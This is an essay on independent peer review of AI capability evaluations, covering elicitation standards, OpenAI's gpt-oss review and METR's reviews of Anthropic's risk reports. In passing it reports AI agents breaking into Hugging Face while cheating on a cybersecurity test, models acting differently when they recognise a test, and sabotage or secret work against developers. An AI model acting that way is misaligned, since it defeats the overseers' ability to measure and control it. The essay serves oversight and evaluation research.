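UK AISI has since standardised its own practice. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* tells researchers to choose a baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly and try every prompting technique that might help. It cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to 20 times the computing power.

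The institute's researchers also report techniques that didn't work. This could be the part of the protocol most useful to a reviewer, because a list of failed techniques makes it easier to notice one that wasn't tried. But UK AISI presents these reports as a way for its own staff to share knowledge, so an outside reviewer may never see them. It also calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and treats the more creative parts of its checklist as evolving norms. A quality assurance unit could confirm that a researcher had completed the checklist but couldn't tell whether the prompts were good.

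The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers elicitation. The code is voluntary, as Georgetown University's CSET explains, and is meant to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gives a clear, short account of the relevant appendix. Developers who sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their effort must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way they expect the model to be used. Elicitation methods include adjusting the computing budget, tools, scaffolding and prompts, and training the model further.

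The requirement to match likely attackers gives "sufficient" a clearer meaning, because the evaluators only have to do about as well as a realistic attacker, rather than find the best possible method. The institute in London takes a similar approach, considering an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. A reviewer can then ask whether the assumed attacker is realistic, and whether the evaluators had at least as much skill and money. The state-of-the-art requirement is less helpful where the whole field has overlooked a technique, because an evaluator could use the best methods known in June and still miss an ability that a new method reveals in September.

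Signatories must also engage qualified independent evaluators, unless they have shown that the model is as safe as an earlier one, or can't find any after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says that these evaluators should get adequate access, for example to the model's reasoning and to the version with the fewest safety measures. Without such access, a reviewer who has only the transcripts can point out that nobody tried a particular tool, but can't find out whether it would have worked.

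Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators make developers state and justify each of their assumptions, including that elicitation was adequate. They also think developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well. If they are right, a reviewer may often have to report that nobody knows whether elicitation was sufficient, even though the evaluators did everything that could reasonably be asked of them.

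### An outside review of OpenAI's worst-case tests

OpenAI had outsiders review its elicitation before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Because the model was open-weight, anyone could download it and train it further, and OpenAI couldn't take it back. The company therefore needed to know what a hostile user could train it to do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a process the paper calls malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI trained one version on biological tasks with web browsing and another on hacking challenges.

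The reviewers were METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they received a draft of the paper and non-public details of the training data and methods, and had a one-hour question session with the authors. The transcripts and early results came from a different model, o4-mini, on which OpenAI had first tried the method.

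According to METR (2025), OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that concerned better elicitation or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days. METR didn't assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. This was still a technical review rather than a conformance check, because the reviewers asked whether the method was good enough to support the conclusion.

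The main dispute was over how much depended on ProtocolQA, a set of questions about faults in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and ProtocolQA was the exception. A weak result on that one test could therefore keep a model below the threshold that OpenAI calls "High" capability. These are the recommendations that METR marked as high-urgency, followed by the high-urgency ones that OpenAI declined:

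| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA results are robust | OpenAI reran the models on a corrected version; the earlier one had overstated performance |
| Train the model on data more like ProtocolQA | OpenAI added procedures containing deliberate errors |
| Plot scores against the amount of computing or number of attempts | OpenAI says it did so for biology and cybersecurity; METR found plots for one test |
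| State what resources the assumed attacker has | OpenAI added a definition |
| Separate refusals from inability | OpenAI reported refusals separately |
| Publish clear criteria for "High" capability | METR considers this only partly addressed |
| Generate several answers and keep the best in all the tests | Declined: OpenAI expected little further gain |
| Stop using ProtocolQA in the thresholds | Declined: OpenAI thought this would leave a major gap |
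| Estimate how far an open model could fill in where closed models refuse | Declined: OpenAI expected to learn little, because closed models rarely refused its harmless test tasks |

OpenAI says it received 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers labelled high-urgency. These counts are hard to reconcile with METR's. METR made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. The other reviewers made only five, so at most 11 should be high-urgency. METR also says OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17, but METR's table adds up to eight. OpenAI and METR may have split or merged some items differently, but a reader can't tell which ones. OpenAI told METR why it had rejected recommendations, but the model card gives reasons for only three of the 11 that OpenAI didn't act on.

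After the review, OpenAI concluded that neither retrained version reached "High" capability. The earlier o3 model still scored highest on four of the five biology tests, and the retrained hacking model performed about as well as o3. There is good evidence that OpenAI made a serious effort, because it trained the model with its own advanced methods, which few attackers could match, and improved the tests based on outside advice.

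Its hacking results still leave some doubt. In 30 trials of each simulated attack on a computer network, the model never succeeded. By the calculation above, its success rate could still be as high as about 10%, which would give an attacker who made 12 attempts a 70% chance of at least one success. The model also failed when OpenAI gave it a rough plan of each attack, which is better evidence of inability than more unaided failures would have been. On the separate hacking challenges, OpenAI says that its scores are probably "lower bounds" because better elicitation could raise them substantially. That seems inconsistent with its reason for not trying the best-of-several method more widely, which was that it expected little gain.

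An estimate that is too low can still support the conclusion if the model is far enough below the threshold. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI hasn't published the threshold. It told METR that it makes the decision through a "holistic process", and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't share those thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Without the threshold, a reviewer can suggest ways to raise a score but can't judge whether the gap is wide enough to make further elicitation unnecessary.

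OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, as it later did with METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the draft paper and the published version because the company treats drafts as confidential. METR had used the comparison to discuss how OpenAI responded to its recommendation on clear criteria. FDA similarly lets a laboratory omit from the pathology report any changes made before the pathologist signs it, though this parallel is an inference.

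## What a documented review of an AI evaluation could contain

The outside reviewers of gpt-oss did not know OpenAI's threshold. A fuller review would begin with the evaluators' written judgments and end with a published account of which judgments changed and why. Most parts of such a review have a counterpart in pathology peer review. The case for combining them in AI evaluation is inferred from toxicology, though AI evaluators have already tried some of them separately.

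### Fixing the judgments first

Before anyone else looks at the results, the graders would lock their grades and mark the ones they were unsure about. The evaluators would write a page or so on their conclusions, the kind of attacker they had in mind, what they tried that didn't work, and why they stopped. They would publish this account with the results, whereas a laboratory may discard the study pathologist's narrative.

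A survey at Anthropic shows why the original judgments are worth keeping. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research and development. The model was too capable for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on the opinions of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding. The lowest probability they could choose was "unlikely", meaning under 50%, and five of the 16 gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

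METR found that one of the five had never answered the question directly, so the accurate count was 15 out of 16. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. The bigger problem is that Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied a higher risk. Nobody asked the other 11 to reconsider, although some of them may have underestimated the model. A pathologist who re-examines the borderline livers of treated rats, but not those of the controls, biases a study in a similar way (the comparison is an inference). Readers can spot the problem because Anthropic disclosed that five people had first answered differently.

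### Who reviews, and what they read

The reviewer would be able to run the model and would have access to every transcript, including those from pilot runs and runs that the evaluators discarded. The rule for choosing which transcripts to review would be public, and a sensible one is to include all the passes, all the failures that the graders marked as uncertain, and a random sample of the other failures. Someone else would shuffle these and hide the grades, so that the reviewer forms an opinion before seeing them. The reviewer would check the grades for consistency afterwards, whereas a pathology reviewer normally sees the original diagnoses from the start.

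Qualified reviewers are scarce and have a great deal to read. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that they had six days on site in total, and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' outputs often left out key details or were wrong or overconfident.

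Reviewers of evaluations will also need AI to search long transcripts, so they should say which transcripts a person read. More money would help, but METR's team inside Anthropic still has only six people, even though METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Developers could save full reviews for evaluations where changing a few grades might affect a model's release.

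A reviewer who depends on the developer might not press an objection. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. But Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators embedded in a company shouldn't have other significant business with it.

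It would help if the people whose work is under review didn't choose the reviewer. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could make that choice. The trust elects some of the company's directors and can request an external review of the risk reports. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't requested one for the August 2026 report.

### A sample statement

After the review, the reviewer and the original grader would discuss their differences. If they couldn't agree on a grade, three other graders would each write down a verdict without seeing the earlier ones, and the majority would decide. A pathology working group can report a consensus when its members split three to two, so the review's change log would include the votes. It would also give a reason for each decision, but would leave out the discussion that led to it so that participants could speak candidly.

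Here is a statement for an invented evaluation, in which the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that passes more than 15% of its runs:

> *Peer-review statement: Model X, server intrusion*
>
> The evaluators ran Model X five times on each of 40 tasks, using a version trained not to refuse. They locked their grades on 3 March, with 20 passes in 200 runs (10%), and concluded that elicitation was sufficient and that the model was below the 15% limit. The reviewer works for an outside organisation that the developer pays, and had access to all 200 transcripts, the pilot runs and the model. Between 5 and 16 March, the reviewer read 100 transcripts: all 20 passes, the 30 failures that the evaluators had marked uncertain, and 50 of the other 150 failures, chosen at random. The reviewer graded these before seeing the evaluators' grades. An AI model searched the remaining 100 for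 cheating, but nobody read them in full. The reviewer disagreed with eight grades, none of them in the random sample. The evaluators accepted five changes, the reviewer withdrew one objection, and a panel decided the other two. The final count is 24 passes (12%). The reviewer does not agree that elicitation was sufficient. Twenty-five failed runs ended at the spending limit of $50. The evaluators repeated them with a limit of $200, and four succeeded, but these are not in the final count. The evaluators reply that the attacker they had in mind could not spend that much. The developer declined a request for the model's training data and removed technical details of two attacks from the public log. The reviewer has read those details, and they do not affect the conclusions. The reviewer signed this statement on 20 March, and the change log is attached.

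The log would take up less than a page:

| Runs | Original grade | Final grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Fail | The model found the answer in a file that the evaluators had left on the server by mistake |
| 1 | Pass | Pass | The reviewer withdrew the objection after checking the command's output |
| 4 | Fail | Pass | The attack works only after the server restarts, which the criteria allow |
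| 1 | Fail | Pass | Panel, 3 to 0: the model read the hidden file but made a typing error in its answer |
| 1 | Fail | Fail | Panel, 2 to 1: the attack gave access to the server but not to the hidden file |

With these documents, a reader can see that two experts agreed and can also check whether a different decision would have changed the result. If the split vote had gone the other way, for example, the pass rate would have been 12.5%, still below the limit.

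The unread transcripts matter more. The reviewer found no mistakes in the random sample of 50 failures, but if seven of the 150 had been misgraded, a sample of that size would miss all seven about 5% of the time. Seven more passes would bring the total to 31, or 15.5%, just over the limit. Somebody should read the other 100 transcripts before the developer relies on the result.

Resolving the dispute over elicitation would take more runs and an expert on attackers. Adding the four extra successes gives 28 passes, or 14%, but the model might do better still with $400. However, the evaluators reran only failed runs, and some of those might have passed the second time even with $50. Repeating the 25 runs at both limits would separate the effect of the budget from luck. Someone who studies attackers, rather than a vote of three graders, should determine whether a likely attacker could spend $200.

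Two of the disclosures in the statement follow existing practice in AI. One is modelled on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the risk of AI agents going rogue inside four companies, which opens by stating whether redacted information was important to the conclusions. The other, the line about the training data, follows Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, in which the non-profit promises to report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. The log, the panel and the sampling rule are inferred from toxicology.

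### Where the comparison with pathology breaks down

A reviewer of an AI evaluation has some advantages over a pathologist. Ten people can read identical copies of a transcript at the same time, and a program can search thousands of transcripts for the same mistake. The evaluators can also run the model again, whereas a pathologist can cut more sections from a preserved kidney but can't repeat a two-year study on the same rat. However, a rerun usually differs from the original, so reruns show how often the model succeeds rather than whether a particular grade was right. The developer also has to preserve the exact version of the model, or the rerun will test a different one.

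Pathologists can look up the difference between a hyperplasia and an adenoma in INHAND, but AI evaluators have no comparable reference for deciding whether an unexpected solution is a success or cheating. Until they have one, many entries in a change log will probably be about what the criteria meant. AEF-1, an early standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, addresses a different problem, the conditions that evaluators work under.

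An AI model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, a problem pathologists don't have when they examine a rat's liver. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objected that Anthropic had relied on artificial scenarios without analysing in depth how often its model recognised them or how this changed the model's behaviour. Having another grader read the same transcripts can't correct for such a change.

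The most important difference is that one company often fills all the roles that toxicology divides between sponsor, study pathologist and regulator. An AI developer may build the model, test it, grade the results and decide whether they are good enough for release. FDA inspectors can read the records a toxicology laboratory keeps in its files, but if no inspector visits an AI developer, records that stay in its files protect nobody outside the company. The case for publishing the change log is therefore stronger than in toxicology.

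### METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments

METR has come closest to publishing a peer review of a developer's judgments. After its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR reviewed two more of Anthropic's arguments, one about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and the other about automated research. These are technical reviews, because METR asks whether the evidence supports Anthropic's conclusions.

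For each major claim, METR rates whether Anthropic explained the evidence clearly and whether the reasoning supports the claim, and separately states whether it agrees with the claim. For example, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but thought that the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to establish this. It based its agreement on its own tests and on the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. A review that recorded only whether METR agreed would have left out its objection to Anthropic's evidence.

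METR also questioned Anthropic's elicitation. Anthropic had tested how well the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and described the score as an approximate upper bound with maximal elicitation. METR expected that more training could raise the score. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors.

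The sabotage review includes something like a change log, in which METR marks the objections it dropped or downgraded after private correspondence. For example, METR had a significant concern about whether Anthropic's training environments rewarded power-seeking. It downgraded this to a minor concern after Anthropic shared more about its automated scan and the human checks. Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, and that people had checked whether those seemed worse than the rest.

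METR published two versions of its automated-research review. One covers Anthropic's report as METR received it, and the other takes account of corrections that Anthropic was expected to make. An appendix lists the differences, so the miscounted survey answer stays on record after Anthropic corrects it. It would be good for every review to record corrections this way. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That makes sense for a security hole. But if a developer uses the time to correct a faulty analysis and publishes only the corrected version, the original judgment disappears, as it can in a contemporaneous pathology review.

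These reviews still fall short of the proposal. METR worked largely from Anthropic's report, internal documents and answers to questions, so it assessed the argument more than the individual grades. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the automated-research review. It didn't, and the review needed no redactions, but METR wants to limit such control to redactions in future.

### Confidential evidence

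Publishing some transcripts would help attackers or competitors. METR dealt with this in the sabotage review by reading the five passages Anthropic had removed from the public report. It asked whether the stated reasons for the redactions were right, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they mattered to any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions broadly reasonable, although it thought Anthropic could publish some information from one passage with little downside.

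This works less well when the confidential material is the main evidence. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that redactions in its report covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

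A change log for grades is easier to publish, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from an entry such as "fail changed to pass, attack works after a restart". A second qualified reader could check the full version at the developer's office, which would also limit the real risk of leaks from reviewers. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

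### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced the following month that METR had started. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

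With that access, METR could review grading and elicitation as well as check whether Anthropic follows its own procedures. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio is reviewing the judgments in the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. Transluce's assignment is the closest to a peer review of evaluations. For six weeks from early December, its staff will examine the quality and scope of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. They will have access to many transcripts, the models' unedited reasoning and at least one model that only OpenAI uses. Transluce takes no payment and controls what its report says, but OpenAI approves the Transluce staff involved, decides on further access and can request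 redactions. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the evaluation team will at least see them.

Of the other three, Apollo Research will assess four claims about whether models might secretly work against OpenAI and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This is all technical work, and thezvi complains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI's pilot therefore has the opposite gap from the GLP rules, which require a conformance check but no review of the diagnoses.

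Critics also say that the assessors have much less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

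Employees may know about a failed elicitation technique that nobody wrote down, so the reviewer needs them to speak freely. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it informally unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule could make employees more comfortable speaking informally, but it also lets OpenAI refuse to confirm an awkward remark, though Apollo is allowed to report that refusal.

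Fear of dismissal is a more serious threat to candour. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to help a reviewer. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A developer could go further and promise in writing that nobody will lose their job for answering a reviewer's questions.

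### What the White House accord requires of an auditor

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It calls on companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls".

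Neither phrase makes clear whether the outsider should examine judgments. An auditor who checked only for conformance could approve an evaluation in which the graders had wrongly failed a dozen runs. Companies that also wanted a technical review could require in the auditor's contract a second grading of selected transcripts, an opinion on elicitation, and a published log of what changed.
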